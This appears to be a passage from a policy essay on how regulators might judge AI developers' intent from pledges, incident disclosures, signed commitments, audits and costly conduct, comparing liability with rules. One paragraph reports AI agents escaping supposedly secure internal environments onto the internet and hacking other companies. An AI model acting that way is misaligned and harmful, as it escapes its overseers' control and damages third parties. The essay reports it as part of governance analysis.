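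Promises can also change. The institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their AI became too dangerous, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Polborn's model would predict this retreat from cautious developers with a less cautious rival, but companies that never meant to pause could also have retreated.

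Counts of disclosed incidents are even harder to interpret, because a company that discloses three of its four incidents looks worse than one that discloses one of its ten. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. These two companies, the highest-rated in the index, may have had more incidents because their models are more capable, or they may have been better at finding and reporting them.

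Signatures on voluntary commitments barely distinguish the companies. Anthropic, which has the highest score in the index, and xAI, which has a failing score, both signed the White House accord of September 2026. All six signers are American, so a missing signature may reflect a company's nationality more than its care.

Resources matter for liability and are easier to measure, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. It is harder to know which assets a court could reach, since a subsidiary may have far less money than its parent, and a company with a high market value may have little cash. It is also impossible to infer from a company's wealth how it would choose to spend it.

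Outside audits may provide better evidence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given developers of the most advanced AI until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Once all these developers have to hire an auditor, having one will no longer distinguish careful companies, but the auditors' findings still could if regulators or the public see them.

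### Whether conduct can reveal intent

The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for actual safety practice, citing differences between what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say and what their companies do. Conduct is better evidence that a developer cares about victims when developers who don't care would be unlikely to imitate it. Suppose half of all developers care, and that 90% of those who care and 80% of those who don't publish a safety framework. Seeing a framework raises the chance that a developer cares only from 50% to 53%. If 30% of those who care and 3% of those who don't would delay a profitable release to make it safer, seeing a delay raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

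Anthropic's delay in training its next model is evidence of this more costly kind. But the delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which a company that cared only about profit would also want. A company could also delay because it thinks the danger is high or fears lawsuits, without any special concern for victims.

A company's response to a change can help show whether it is indifferent to harm or mistaken about the danger. It should respond to higher compensation for harm if it is indifferent, and to new evidence of danger if it is mistaken. In practice, laws, evidence and competitors all change at once, so the response would give only a rough idea of intent.

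However, a regulator choosing between liability and the rule may not need to know a developer's intent. In the one-developer test above, liability still performed better than the rule when one developer cared fully about victims, but the rule performed better when that developer was severely short of money or had a very low estimate of the danger. A company's accounts and internal risk estimates would therefore be more useful to the regulator than its mission statement.
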